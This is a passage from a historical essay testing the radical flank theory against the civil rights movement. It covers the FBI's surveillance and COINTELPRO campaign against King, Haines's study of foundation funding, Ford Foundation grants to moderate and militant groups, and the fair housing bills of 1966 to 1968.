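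### The warning about Levison and O'Dell

FBI informants had credibly reported that Stanley Levison, a white lawyer and businessman who advised King, helped finance the Communist Party from the mid-1940s to 1956. He apparently dropped out of party affairs around the time he met King. Jack O'Dell, a former party member, raised funds and helped register voters for the SCLC for about 18 months, according to an obituary on History News Network. These histories had a basis in fact, but they did not show that either man was steering King for the party, and in April 1962 the FBI's own Atlanta office reported no significant Communist influence on King. Hoover still had King added to a list of people the Bureau would watch in a national emergency.

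Hoover sent Robert Kennedy "a host of memoranda" about King's associates in 1962 and 1963, according to a 1977 Justice Department task force report. Hoover and Kennedy were already at odds. Kennedy wanted the Bureau to spend less effort on Communists and more on organized crime. The Los Angeles Times' *Kennedys and Hoover* calls King a pawn in the attorney general's struggle to protect his brother from Hoover. King had also enraged Hoover by criticizing the FBI, according to an article in The New York Review of Books.

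President Kennedy warned King on 22 June 1963, the day he tried to talk the leaders out of the March on Washington. O'Dell later recounted on History Matters what King had told him about the conversation. In this account, Kennedy called O'Dell the "number four Communist" in the country and said that southern Democrats were preparing to make an issue of King's connections. He said he would not support the bill if they did so publicly. King asked for proof, and Kennedy agreed to arrange it. The account is second-hand, and O'Dell, whose job was at stake, dates the meeting a day late. But if he is right about the threat, Kennedy was making his support for the bill, his largest concession to the movement, depend partly on whom the SCLC employed.

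King did not immediately agree to the president's request that he stop working with O'Dell and Levison. O'Dell left the SCLC in July, but King continued to work with Levison.

Kennedy's reasoning was close to a negative flank effect. He feared that Levison and O'Dell would make King, and with him the bill, look radical, rather than make King look moderate by comparison. Neither man led a rival organization that the president might have wanted to weaken by helping King.

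### The wiretaps

Robert Kennedy considered a wiretap on King in July 1963. At a 1975 hearing, counsel for the Church Committee asked Evans, the FBI's former liaison with Kennedy, whether Kennedy had suggested it. Evans said his memory was "necessarily very dim" and relied on the documents he had been shown. In October 1963 Hoover asked for taps on King's home and the SCLC's New York office, and Kennedy agreed. Today in Civil Liberties History's *AG Robert Kennedy Approves FBI Wiretaps on Martin Luther King* dates his approval to 10 October and attributes it to continued pressure from Hoover, whose claims neither Kennedy brother had challenged.

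The electronic surveillance lasted from 24 October 1963 to 21 June 1966. Agents were supposed to listen for contacts with Communists, but they used little discretion, and collecting damaging personal information became a major aim. According to the House committee, they also recorded King's conversations with government officials. The surveillance had been running for a month when Johnson telephoned King on 25 November 1963 to ask for his help.

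The FBI needed the attorney general's approval to tap a telephone, but a 1954 memorandum let the bureau's director authorize hidden microphones himself. In January 1964 agents put a microphone in King's room at a Washington hotel, and over the next two years they installed at least fourteen more in hotels around the country.

By then the Bureau had reversed its assessment of the Communist threat. In August 1963 its Domestic Intelligence Division concluded that the party had worked hard to influence Black Americans but largely failed. Hoover replied that the same people had been wrong about Fidel Castro. On 30 August, two days after the March on Washington, the division's head, William Sullivan, apologized and called King "the most dangerous Negro of the future in this Nation". APM Reports' *Other FBI files* quotes his later testimony that he and his men had changed their findings to avoid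 being transferred or fired.

Sullivan's memorandum shows how official papers can mislead anyone looking for a flank effect. Sullivan was writing what his superior wanted to read, so the memorandum is less reliable evidence of what officials feared than a private warning written before the Bureau acted would normally be. The Bureau's leaders knew that their case against King could look like a personal attack. In October Alan Belmont, another senior official, called a new FBI analysis of Communism and the movement "highly explosive" and said it could be read that way, according to the task force report on The Black Vault.

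### A replacement for King

On 23 December 1963 FBI officials met for nine hours to discuss ways of "neutralizing King as an effective Negro leader". About two weeks later Sullivan proposed in a memorandum that the Bureau promote a successor to relieve the confusion once King had been "taken off his pedestal". Today in Civil Liberties History's *FBI's William C. Sullivan Proposes Bureau Promote "A New Negro Leader"* dates the proposal to 8 January 1964. Hoover wrote on the memorandum that he was glad the division had finally seen the light.

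The plan to replace King was a crude attempt by officials to choose the movement's leadership. It resembles the preference for moderates that the flank theory predicts, but King was the best-known advocate of nonviolence. Sullivan's stated reason was Communism, and he proposed the plan six months before the Harlem riot.

Over the next few years the Bureau tried to persuade two colleges not to give King honorary degrees, asked a cardinal to prevent King's meeting with the pope, and urged a magazine not to publish favourable articles about him. In November 1964 Hoover publicly called him "the most notorious liar" in the country. Soon afterwards King received an anonymous package containing a surveillance recording and a threatening letter. His associates said he took it as an attempt to make him kill himself.

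Wilkins and Farmer went to Washington to ask FBI officials to stop the Bureau's campaign against King. According to the Church Committee, the officials replied that if King wanted war, the Bureau was "prepared to give it to him". Wilkins and Farmer both had access to Johnson, but their appeal did not end the campaign.

Moderates could also cooperate with the FBI against fellow activists. In June 1963 Robert Hayling, a Black dentist who advised the NAACP's youth council in St. Augustine, Florida, told a reporter that he and others had armed themselves against the Ku Klux Klan. The NAACP's national leaders repudiated the remark and assured the FBI that they were working to silence him, according to the Civil Rights Movement Archive. They later removed him from his post, and he and other local activists left to seek help from the SCLC, which took them in. The FBI was soon planning to ruin the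 SCLC's president, Martin Luther King Jr.

### Who gave the orders

| Action | Who decided | What officials outside the FBI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to King, June 1963 | President Kennedy | He delivered it himself |
| Telephone taps, October 1963 | Robert Kennedy, at Hoover's request | He approved them in advance |
| Hotel microphones, from January 1964 | FBI | The attorney general's approval became necessary only in 1965 |
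| Plan for a new leader, January 1964 | Sullivan, with Hoover's approval | The Justice Department had no role in the covert campaign |
| Anonymous package, November 1964 | FBI; Sullivan said Hoover authorized it | The House committee could not fix personal responsibility |
| Briefings against King, 1964 to 1968 | FBI | White House staff, members of Congress and agencies received them |
| Programme against "Black nationalists", from August 1967 | FBI | The FBI could not show that it had told anyone |

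The Kennedys are therefore directly responsible for the warning and the first wiretaps. Johnson's White House received enough derogatory material to know that the FBI was prying into King's private life, even if nobody there knew about the anonymous letter. The Church Committee found that presidents and attorneys general had asked for political intelligence, set few limits on how the FBI collected it, and shown a "reluctance to know" the details. In 1967, for example, Attorney General Ramsey Clark demanded information about riots without setting rules for gathering it, and the FBI responded by setting up a programme of informants in Black neighbourhoods.

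Nicholas Katzenbach, who followed Robert Kennedy as attorney general, told the senators in *Statement of Nicholas deB. Katzenbach* that the extent of the campaign against King had "shocked and appalled" him. The House committee concluded that he had learned, at least afterwards, about microphones in King's hotel rooms, though he may not have known the full extent of the campaign. In the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), one former attorney general said he had been too busy to know what the Bureau was doing, and another said he could not have stopped it anyway.

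### The programme of 1967

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was the FBI's name for secret operations to disrupt American political groups. The Bureau approved 2,370 of them between 1956 and 1971, against targets that included Communists and the Ku Klux Klan. In August 1967 it opened a programme against what it called "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups".

The programme's targets ranged from the Black Panthers to SNCC, the SCLC and most Black student groups. The supervisor admitted that many were not what people would now call nationalist "but which were in fact primarily black". He believed that smaller groups would commit less violence, so agents tried to discourage people from joining, including people who had done nothing violent. They also spread false rumours that members were informants and tried to turn armed groups against each other. In southern California they tried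 to worsen a feud between the Panthers and a group called US, whose members killed four Panthers. The San Diego office could not attribute the shootings and beatings there to any single operation, but it claimed that the programme had caused "a substantial amount of the unrest".

The Bureau formally added King himself in March 1968. By then he had broken with Johnson over Vietnam, and APM Reports' *King's FBI File* follows the historian David Garrow in treating King's opposition to the war as the main concern of the FBI's last phase of surveillance. But in its memorandum that month, the Bureau gave another reason for targeting the movement's leading moderate: he might become a "messiah" who could unite the militant nationalists if he abandoned nonviolence. Agents also tried to disrupt the Poor People's Campaign, the protest he was planning in Washington.

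### Two explanations for the moderates' gains

If the NAACP gained supporters after 1967 while SNCC lost them, donors may have compared the two and chosen the safer one, as Haines argues. But the FBI was also sabotaging SNCC, and the NAACP could have gained from its competitor's collapse even if fear made no one more generous. In the California feud, agents also encouraged some of the violence that made militants frightening, so militancy cannot be treated as an outside pressure to which the government merely responded.

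The problem is different for the laws of 1964 and 1965, since the FBI's programme against black nationalists did not yet exist. King was then bargaining with Johnson while Hoover tried to destroy him, so the claim that officials favoured moderates holds for Johnson but not for Hoover. In Haines's account, the audience decides who counts as radical, and Johnson and Hoover disagreed about King, whom Hoover considered a dangerous radical.

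A defender of the theory could reply that governments often repress militants and reward moderates at the same time, in response to the same alarm. This may describe how Washington treated the Panthers and the Urban League, but it does not explain the anonymous package sent to King. The House committee thought the campaign against King lasted as long as it did only because Hoover personally disliked him, in which case militants had little to do with it. The committee may have overstated Hoover's role, though, because the Bureau used similar methods on hundreds of people he had never met.

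The FBI also interfered with the moderates' income, which Haines uses as his main measure. In October 1966 it heard that the Ford Foundation might give the SCLC three million dollars, and asked a former agent who was a senior official at the Ford Motor Company to try to block the grant. The Urban League, the most conservative group on Haines's list, fired an employee after the Bureau approached a source in a foundation that supported the League. Donors' unease about King's politics might explain a fall in the SCLC's income in those years, but the FBI was also discouraging them from giving.

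### The sealed recordings

In 1977 a federal judge, John Lewis Smith, ordered the FBI's surveillance material on King sealed. Its opening date is usually given as 2027, though a court could change that. Some written summaries of the wiretaps remained outside the seal. Garrow (2019), in *The troubling legacy of Martin Luther King*, explains that the Justice Department had already made the FBI share many of its King records with the Church Committee, and that a 1992 law on Kennedy assassination records later covered those copies. Agents who wanted to discredit King wrote the summaries, and historians cannot check them against the recordings until the seal is lifted.

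The federal government released more King files on 21 July 2025, but some of the contents were already public. One item from the National Archives is a CIA inventory of documents about King and his wife, very similar to one on The Black Vault that became public in 2022. The release also includes the Justice Department task force's report on King and the FBI's *Bureauwide Information Program, 77-5* (1977), in which the director tells his field offices that the press already has copies of the report. These few documents do not change the account that Congress gave in the 1970s, though others in the release may contain new information.

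The sealed recordings could matter more to the argument about militants. If they include King's conversations with officials, they may show whether either side mentioned Malcolm X or the danger of riots in private negotiations.

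## Who received the money, 1952 to 1970

Haines rested most of his case on money, which is easier to measure than a president's fears. He compiled the outside income of seven civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970 and asked which ones gained as other activists grew more militant. If militants helped moderates, the Urban League and the NAACP should have received more money. They did, but during the same years the press covered the marches heavily, donors gained new ways to give tax-free, and the country's largest foundation began funding civil rights groups. Any of these could have raised the moderates' income without help from militants.

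### How the study works

Haines tracked each organization's outside income by source: individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies, social clubs and government. If the moderates' outside income rose as the radicals became more prominent, he treated the rise as a sign that the radicals had helped them. He treated a drop as a sign that the radicals had harmed them.

According to Morgan's summary, moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957 and the whole movement's income rose dramatically during the 1960s, but SNCC and CORE generally received less after 1965. An article by the Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the Ford Foundation's records, says Haines linked the growth in giving to press coverage of increasingly militant action and found that moderates benefited most.

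The evidence for a flank effect is stronger after 1965. Before then SNCC's income was growing too, as one would expect if donors were responding to the movement as a whole. After 1965 the income of SNCC and CORE fell while that of the moderates rose, so donors do seem to have been choosing between them. But Congress had already passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, so a preference that appeared only after 1965 cannot help explain either law.

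The rise from 1957 poses a different problem for Haines's argument, because SNCC did not exist until 1960. Megan Ming Francis notes in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that the Legal Defense Fund became fully independent of the NAACP in 1957. Two organizations fundraising separately might well raise more than a single organization would, even without militants.

### Missing figures

Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46 percent of the income figures, and Morgan complains that Haines needed three pages of small-print footnotes to explain this. The broad rise in income during the 1960s was so large that it probably holds if the gaps are spread evenly, but the trends for individual organizations are partly guesses if the gaps cluster in a few of them. The SCLC's trouble with the Voter Education Project suggests that the younger groups are the most likely to have left poor financial records.

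Morgan also objects that Haines treats the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers as important radicals but gives no income for either. She suspects that he could not find reliable figures. This gap matters less than the 46 percent, since the theory predicts changes in the moderates' income, not the radicals'. But it leaves SNCC as the most radical group on his scale, and in 1963 SNCC was still nonviolent and attended White House meetings.

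The table lists some dated sums from other records alongside Haines's ordering. They mix budgets, grants and fundraising totals, so they can't be meaningfully added up or read as a trend across the rows.

| Organization, from moderate to radical | Sums in other records |
|---|---|
| National Urban League | Ford Foundation grants of $600,000, $1.5 million and $375,000 in 1966 |
| NAACP | National budget of $1.2 million in 1963 |
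| Legal Defense Fund | Ford grants of $1 million in 1966 or 1967 and $1.15 million in 1969 |
| Southern Regional Council | First Ford grant in 1953 |
| SCLC | One Ford grant, $230,000, for training ministers in 1968 |
| CORE | One Ford grant, $475,000, for the Cleveland chapter in 1967 |
| SNCC | New York office raised nearly $60,000 in 1963 and $350,000 by October 1964 |

A small uncertainty about the date of the Legal Defense Fund's first large Ford grant can reverse a trend in yearly income. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the $1 million grant to 1966, but Ford's file number for it begins with 067, like the number of the Cleveland grant of 1967. Ford's accounting year may not have matched the calendar year. Anyone compiling yearly income would have to choose a date or divide the money over the years in which the Fund spent it. The last row below assumes four equal parts, only for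 illustration.

| Treatment of the grant | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in 1966 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All in 1967 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Four equal parts | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

In 1967, when the riots peaked, Ford's support for a leading moderate group collapsed under the first treatment, rose sharply under the second, as the flank theory would predict, and did not change under the third. These results differ because the grant's date is uncertain by one year. Its file survives and its amount is known, whereas with an estimated figure the amount could be wrong too.

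The $475,000 grant to Cleveland CORE raises a similar difficulty. It went to one chapter, so it would appear in Ford's records but might not appear in the national office's accounts. CORE was so short of money in 1967 that this amount could turn a decline into a recovery.

Exogenous income also leaves out what Black communities raised for their own campaigns. In *Inspiration from Fundraising History*, an article for organizers, Fincke estimates that poor and working-class Black residents of Birmingham gave about $312,000 over three years, in dollars from the time she wrote. Much of it came from collections in churches and at mass meetings. Haines had good reason to exclude such money, since he wanted to know how outsiders reacted. But a group's outside income could fall without its support falling, and his measure is most likely to understate support for the groups closest to local protest.

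### Other reasons for the rise

Publicity is the simplest alternative explanation. Nonviolent campaigns put the movement on front pages, and readers sent money to whichever organization they had heard of or had been asked by. SNCC's fundraising is good evidence for this, because SNCC was at the radical end of Haines's scale and still prospered. Its New York office, which opened in 1963, raised nearly six times as much in the first part of 1964 as in the whole previous year, according to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Fundraising & the New York Office*. The singer Harry Belafonte toured northern cities that autumn and raised $9,000 to $15,500 a night at house parties.

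In 1965 SNCC's staff tested two fundraising letters. One was signed by John Lewis, SNCC's chairman, and the other by Nathan Schwerner, whose son was one of the three civil rights workers murdered in Mississippi the previous summer. Whichever letter did better would go to all 250,000 people on the mailing list. The fundraisers evidently thought a bereaved white father might persuade donors at least as well as the head of the organization. In their experience, white violence against the movement could lead people to donate. Donors who gave for that reason were not trying to protect themselves from Black militants.

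Most SNCC field secretaries earned $10 a week when they were paid, yet by the end of 1964 the payroll was around $15,000 every two weeks. At that rate, the $350,000 would have covered less than a year of payroll.

Tax law also favoured the moderate half of Haines's list, regardless of what donors thought about tactics. The Southern Regional Council had a tax exemption that most of the direct-action groups lacked. Francis explains that Thurgood Marshall set up the Legal Defense Fund as a separate body in 1940 because of tax concerns. These organizations were therefore ready to receive the money when foundations began giving more to civil rights. The Voter Education Project and the joint fund of 1963 then gave donors lawful ways to fund the other groups, which should have raised income across the movement.

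Funding also grew so much partly because it started from almost nothing. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* counts only three foundations that funded social movements in the early 1950s. In Dobson's account, Jack Greenberg of the Legal Defense Fund recalled that $100 was then a big contribution and $1,000 "a tremendous gift". The small family foundations that gave at all typically gave $5,000 or $10,000. Most of the country's 12,000 or so foundations gave nothing to the movement even in its best years. A few new donors could therefore multiply an organization's income, and their reasons may not have been typical of philanthropists.

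Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Ford's domestic programme money that went to grants relating to Black Americans rose from 2.5 percent to 40 percent, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. General growth in foundation giving is therefore not a sufficient explanation, at least in Ford's case, because the foundation was also giving race a higher priority. The 40 percent figure is much broader than Haines's subject, though, since it includes fellowships, historically Black colleges and arts organizations.

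The decline of SNCC and CORE has rival explanations. In *Organization as Process*, a sociology thesis on the two organizations, Elizabeth Farmer (1986) finds that CORE had serious financial problems by the spring of 1964, before the Harlem riot and two years before it adopted Black Power. This finding does not contradict Haines's turning point of 1965, because an organization can be in trouble while its income is still rising if it spends faster than it collects. But it suggests that Black Power hurt organizations that were already weak.

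SNCC's later positions gave donors reasons to leave that had little to do with comparing it to the NAACP. It spread the slogan of Black Power and formally excluded whites, which Farmer thinks isolated it further. White supporters might have stopped giving because they felt unwelcome rather than afraid. They might then have given their money to the NAACP or to opponents of the Vietnam War, or kept it. Yearly totals for seven organizations don't show which they did. Researchers would need to compare donor lists to find people who stopped giving to SNCC and started giving to a moderate group. The FBI was also discouraging donors in these years, which makes the fall in donations to SNCC even harder to explain.

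### Ford's choice of partners

Chenoweth and Schock cite Haines's studies and "Channeling Black Insurgency", a 1986 article by the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, when they describe what moderate civil rights groups gained from radicals. Haines's theory is that donors reward moderates for being less alarming, while the title of the 1986 article suggests that donors use money to guide a movement into forms they prefer. Both theories predict that the money comes after the protest, but they differ on whether donors would ignore militants or try to change them. Ford's files contain evidence on both points because its staff wrote down what they hoped to achieve.

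Ford had become the world's first billion-dollar foundation by the mid-1950s, with assets four times those of its nearest rival. It had made a few small civil rights grants since 1952, but under its president Henry Heald, staff understood that race was a forbidden subject. Christopher Edley, a lawyer and the foundation's first Black programme officer, challenged this in 1965, arguing that Ford had done little about racial problems and ought to help put the new Civil Rights Act into practice. The money therefore followed both protest and a new law, and the law was the reason Edley gave. Judges and schools had to be made to apply the Act, which gave a foundation respectable work to fund.

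Edley visited the SCLC, CORE and SNCC and decided that none of them could provide the movement with continuing, reasonable leadership. His report, as the Rockefeller Archive Center describes it, also presented Ford as a possible moderating influence that might "reduce the dominant role of the man in the street". This is stronger evidence than Haines's income figures because a donor's employee gave the reason in private before the large grants began. But Edley was writing for Ford's president, who disliked the whole subject, and may have chosen the argument most likely to win him over. It is also unclear whether "the man in the street" meant marchers or rioters. If Edley meant marchers, he was treating King's organization as part of the problem.

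In 1966 McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, replaced Heald at the Ford Foundation. On 2 August he told the Urban League's annual banquet in Philadelphia that full equality for Black Americans was the country's most urgent domestic concern, but warned that foundations would have to be selective. The League benefited most. Its three Ford grants of 1966 came to nearly $2.5 million, about three times what guests at the 1963 breakfast had pledged to all the organizations combined. The grants paid for a headquarters, housing projects and family planning education. By 1970 the League was receiving just over $4 million a year from Ford, far more than any other civil rights group.

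Carmichael had led the chant of "Black Power" in Mississippi less than two months before Bundy's speech. The writer Robert Allen saw "a hidden relationship" between the two events. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by the socialist organization Solidarity, that Ford was about to attempt a "penetration of the black militant movement" similar to the one he accused it of in the Third World. The dates are partly consistent with his account, since Bundy greatly enlarged a programme just as a new threat appeared. But Edley had argued for the programme a year before the slogan became famous, so Black Power cannot have been the original reason for it.

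The archive's account, which draws on the historian Karen Ferguson, is closest to Haines's theory in its description of 1967. As the riots peaked and Black Power groups made new demands, uneasy Ford staff tried to strengthen the movement's moderating forces. But Ford was new to the field and had simpler reasons to choose the League. The League was more than fifty years old, had the offices and accountants to handle large grants, and had received support from other foundations for decades. Ford's staff admitted that people considered such organizations "old hat", but their age made them safe to fund because they would still exist when the grant ran out.

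### Cleveland CORE

Ford also funded groups that its staff considered militant. A 1967 strategy paper records that staff had turned their attention to "the more militant civil rights organizations", meaning CORE and the SCLC, and hoped to help both develop "rational, goal-oriented programs". That year Ford granted $475,000 to CORE's chapter in Cleveland, Ohio, partly to register voters. CORE had adopted Black Power a year earlier, and the grant was more than twice the size of the only one Ford ever gave to King's SCLC. Ford never gave SNCC any money.

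Ford's funding of CORE fits channelling rather than a simple preference for moderates, because Ford's staff chose a militant group for its militancy and hoped to make it less militant. *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (Kohl-Arenas and Francis 2020) offers another reading, taken from Ferguson, who argues that Ford and CORE already agreed about a good deal. Both favoured a moderate version of Black Power that would organize poor neighbourhoods, train leaders and help people to move up within the existing economy. Ford's leadership programme left out those who wanted separate Black institutions or an end to economic exploitation. On this account, the important division was within Black Power, and CORE was on the same side as the donors.

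The grant was a political disaster for Ford. CORE registered voters only in Cleveland's Black neighbourhoods, and the *New York Times* reported on its front page in July 1967 that this might help Carl Stokes, a Black candidate for mayor. Stokes won a few months later. Critics accused Ford of swinging the election, and some, mainly in the South, accused it of stirring up unrest in the cities, although its staff had been trying to ease it. Even the grants to moderates had brought hate mail and threats to boycott Ford cars, although the carmaker was separate from the foundation.

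Ford officials were also nervous about the SCLC grant. It paid for a week of leadership training for 150 Black ministers in Miami in February 1968, while King was planning the Poor People's Campaign. Bryant George, a Ford programme officer and himself a minister, attended and found the meeting badly organized. He wrote a separate three-page memorandum assuring his superiors that the protest was not on the agenda, and reported having asked King and several colleagues about their purposes. Ford evidently did not want its money spent on a march, but King continued to plan one.

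When Congress held hearings on foundations in 1969, members questioned Bundy closely about the Cleveland grant. His staff had prepared notes on nineteen controversial grants, with the SCLC third on the list and CORE fourth. Conservative senators then added limits on foundation money for voter registration to that year's tax law. According to HistPhil's *Poll Power, Money Power* (2019), one rule required organizations like the Voter Education Project to work in at least five states at once. The project survived, but the southern registration campaigns that depended on it dwindled.

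Neither CORE nor the SCLC received a second Ford grant. By 1970 Ford's staff working on race had turned mainly to lawsuits and investment in Black businesses, hoping that protest would become less necessary. By then the militants had made it riskier for Ford to fund the movement, including the voter registration work that moderates had supported since 1961. The flank effect was probably negative for that part of the movement.

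### Whether donors changed the movement

If donors channelled the movement, moderates may have given something up in accepting their money. Francis offers the most detailed example, from a generation earlier. In 1916 the NAACP was running the largest campaign in American history against lynching and mob violence, which it considered the greatest obstacle to equality. By 1925 it was badly short of money and had no large donor for this work. The American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, then offered the NAACP the largest donation it had ever received, on condition that it worked on education. The lawsuits that followed eventually led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation.

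Francis calls this "movement capture", meaning that private funders use their money to influence what a vulnerable organization works on. They can attach a grant to a new goal or make an existing goal more prominent. She expects capture to be most likely when an organization is young and has few possible funders, or when its finances are unstable. To trace the change, she read the NAACP board's minutes from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often they mentioned racial violence, labour, education and voting. She also compared the NAACP's papers with the Fund's, because the Fund's papers alone made the arrangement look like a friendly partnership.

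Counting topics in minutes shows when the NAACP's agenda changed but not why, so the argument that donors captured that agenda depends on the correspondence. Kohl-Arenas and Francis recount letters in which NAACP leaders tried and failed to redirect the money to work against racial violence, which is hard to reconcile with a free choice. However, the Garland Fund's directors were white radicals who moved the NAACP from one cause to another with no wish to protect the powerful from it. Donors can therefore redirect a movement without intending to moderate it, and a change of agenda after a grant does not prove that moderation was their aim.

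Kohl-Arenas describes a harsher bargain from the 1960s, outside the civil rights organizations. Cesar Chavez, who led a California farm workers' union, first applied for federal anti-poverty money in 1965 because he feared that more moderate groups with grants would water down his movement. The government awarded him $500,000 but withdrew it when growers protested. Later in the decade, Ford and other foundations helped him set up a service organization, on terms that ruled out economic pressure on the growers. He accepted the terms after hard negotiation, and the movement retreated from organizing workers. The condition was explicit and affected the movement's central aim, whereas Lewis recalled no such terms on SNCC's share of the 1963 fund.

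Andrew Gavin Marshall (2015) goes much further in *Black Liberation and the Foundations of Social Control*. He argues that large foundations existed to protect the wealthy interests that controlled them, and that they supported moderate civil rights groups to build a Black leadership they could work with and to head off a greater threat. Edley's remark about the man in the street fits this argument, but Marshall overstates how united foundations were. Ford's president opposed civil rights grants while Ford's staff argued for them. Most foundations had the same wealth to protect but gave nothing, so if the grants were meant for social control, very few of the wealthy thought it worth paying for.

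James Forman defended taking the Voter Education Project's grants for SNCC's own purposes. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes his explanation. "We would be walking a thin line of contradiction in the American system," he wrote, "but we felt able to do it." SNCC's later history supports him, because the group was more radical in 1966 than it had been before, despite taking foundation money for voter registration in 1962. The Forge, a magazine for organizers, similarly argues that the movement as a whole and its funders influenced each other. It describes fundraising as a contest over strategy in which even a grant report can matter.

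Forman's reply works best for groups that had other sources of money. By 1964 SNCC could raise hundreds of thousands of dollars from house parties and letters, so losing a foundation grant would not have closed it. The NAACP had no such alternative in 1925, which fits Francis's expectation about when capture occurs. The Urban League, deep in debt in 1961, was similarly vulnerable, but there is little sign that donors changed its aims. It had worked on jobs and housing long before Ford paid it to, and Ford did not need to capture an organization that already shared its goals. Ford's grants changed the balance of the movement by enlarging the League while SNCC was shrinking, even though the League's programme stayed much the same.

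## Black Power, riots and the end of the arrangement, 1965 to 1968

A few days after Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act on 6 August 1965, riots broke out in Watts, a Black district of Los Angeles. Others followed in Cleveland, Chicago and San Francisco in 1966, and in more than a hundred cities in the summer of 1967. SNCC and CORE took up Black Power in the same period. After the Voting Rights Act, Congress passed no major civil rights law until April 1968, and by then Johnson and King were no longer allies. This record counts against the idea that fear of militants made officials readier to deal with moderates, since the NAACP should then have done well in Congress.

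### Watts on the telephone

Johnson at first kept his distance from Watts, stressing in a call on 14 August that state and local forces should try to control the riot first, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Telephone conversation # 8539* (1965). Harry McPherson, a lawyer on his staff, recalled in an interview for the LBJ Presidential Library (1969) that Watts affected the White House far more than the Harlem riot of 1964. The Harlem riot had been smaller, and people had half expected trouble there, but Watts was "something different and strange" and seemed to confirm warnings that the worst trouble would come outside the South.

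Johnson told John McCone, the former director of the CIA, "We are on powder kegs in a dozen places," according to a transcript on KC Johnson's website. He talked about unemployment, rats, drugs and whites who moved out when Black families moved in, and said the answer was housing and jobs. In this private conversation he connected a fear of disorder to a remedy, which officials rarely did on the recordings of 1963. But he had favoured that remedy before the riot. In June he had told graduates of Howard University, a historically Black university, that legal freedom was not enough for people the country had held back for so long.

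King telephoned Johnson on 20 August after a discouraging visit to Los Angeles. The transcript's editors, Germany, Matthews and Selverstone, note that both city officials and Black militants had been hostile to him there. King told Johnson that Mayor Sam Yorty and the police chief, William Parker, were "absolutely insensitive" to the problem and that people had been buying guns. He feared that without some new hope "a full-scale race war can develop". When Johnson asked what he recommended, King said it would help to get the city's anti-poverty programme going within days. Johnson agreed to start on it the next morning, and later authorized $25 million.

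Of all the recorded exchanges, this one comes closest to what the flank theory predicts. There was a riot, a moderate leader privately warned of worse, and the president granted his request. King gave Kennedy a similar warning in September 1963 but did not get the troops he wanted. This time he was asking for much less. Los Angeles was the only major city still waiting for approval of its anti-poverty plans, because of Yorty's opposition and disputes about how far poor people should take part in the planning. Johnson could end the delay without new legislation.

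Johnson was also having trouble in Congress. He told King that the Senate had split 43 to 43 on an amendment that would have cut $791 million from an anti-poverty bill of about $1.6 billion. He wanted King to say on television that the president had seen the problem months before. He had asked King in January to lobby for new programmes, but by August he needed help defending an existing one. Earlier on the day they spoke, he had publicly compared a rioter with a Molotov cocktail to a Klansman, and he made sure to tell King about it in case King misunderstood.

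The call ended tensely, on the subject of Vietnam. In July the press had reported that King wanted a negotiated settlement, even with the Vietcong. Johnson implored him to support the war in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *King Feared Race War, LBJ Recording Shows*. The quarrel that eventually ended their partnership had therefore begun ten months before Black Power became a national slogan. It should not be counted as harm that militants did to moderates, because King would have objected to the war even without the riots.

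Johnson also told King to start thinking about a national conference on civil rights. The White House Conference on Civil Rights met on 1 and 2 June 1966 and took its title, "To Fulfill These Rights", from the Howard speech. Later that month Carmichael led the chant of "Black Power" in Mississippi. The moderates still had access to the president, but their next large demand, an end to discrimination in housing, needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

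### The housing bill of 1966

Johnson's civil rights bill of 1966 would have banned racial discrimination in the sale and rental of all housing. Charles Mathias, then a Republican congressman from Maryland, helped get it through the House and later described the effort in *Fair Housing Legislation* (Mathias and Morris, 1999). Estate agents flooded Congress with letters arguing that owners had a right to sell to whomever they liked. Mathias proposed exempting individual homeowners and small landlords, whom members of Congress called "Mrs. Murphy" after an imaginary widow with a boarding house. He also got the House to let agents follow an owner's written instructions to discriminate, unless the agents had solicited them.

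The moderates were willing to bargain. The main civil rights lobby, the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, represented 105 groups, and its lobbyist was Clarence Mitchell of the NAACP. Its members disagreed about whether the weakened section was still worth supporting, but the conference backed it after it survived by 180 votes to 179 on 3 August. The House passed the bill on 9 August by 259 to 157, with 76 Republicans in favour.

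Southern Democrats in the Senate filibustered the bill, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending a filibuster, a step called cloture, required two-thirds of the senators voting, so the bill's supporters needed Republican votes. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, had supplied those votes in 1964, but this time he called the housing section unconstitutional. If anyone could show him what selling a house had to do with interstate commerce, he said, "I'll eat the chimney on the house." Only twelve of the 33 Republicans voted to end debate, and on 19 September the Senate gave up on the bill.

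The bill's subject, fair housing, explains much of its failure. Zasloff (2016) points out in *The Secret History of the Fair Housing Act* that white northerners could look down on segregated lunch counters because banning them would change nothing where they lived. Fair housing would affect their own neighborhoods. King's nonviolent campaign for open housing in Chicago that summer met fierce white opposition. The House had also passed the bill after the Cleveland riot in July, so rioting had not frightened a majority there into voting no.

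Many northern Democrats feared what EBSCO's *Fair Housing Act Outlaws Discrimination in Housing* calls a "white backlash", and it came in November, when the party lost 47 seats in the House and three in the Senate. Paul Douglas of Illinois, who had led the Senate's civil rights supporters for most of two decades, was among those defeated. He had lost white support in Chicago partly over open housing. Riots and nonviolent marches both preceded the election, and the seat totals alone don't show what effect each had.

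### Fair housing by date

In August 1967, after the worst summer of riots so far, the House passed a smaller bill that would protect civil rights workers from violence but left out housing. When the Senate took it up in January 1968, southerners filibustered even this bill, so Walter Mondale, a Minnesota Democrat, and Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican and the Senate's only Black member, decided they might as well add a strong housing section.

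| Date in 1968 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 February | Mondale and Brooke propose the housing section |
| 20 February | Cloture fails, 55 to 37 |
| 21 February | Senate refuses to set the bill aside, 58 to 34 |
| 26–28 February | Dirksen announces that he is open to a compromise, then introduces one |
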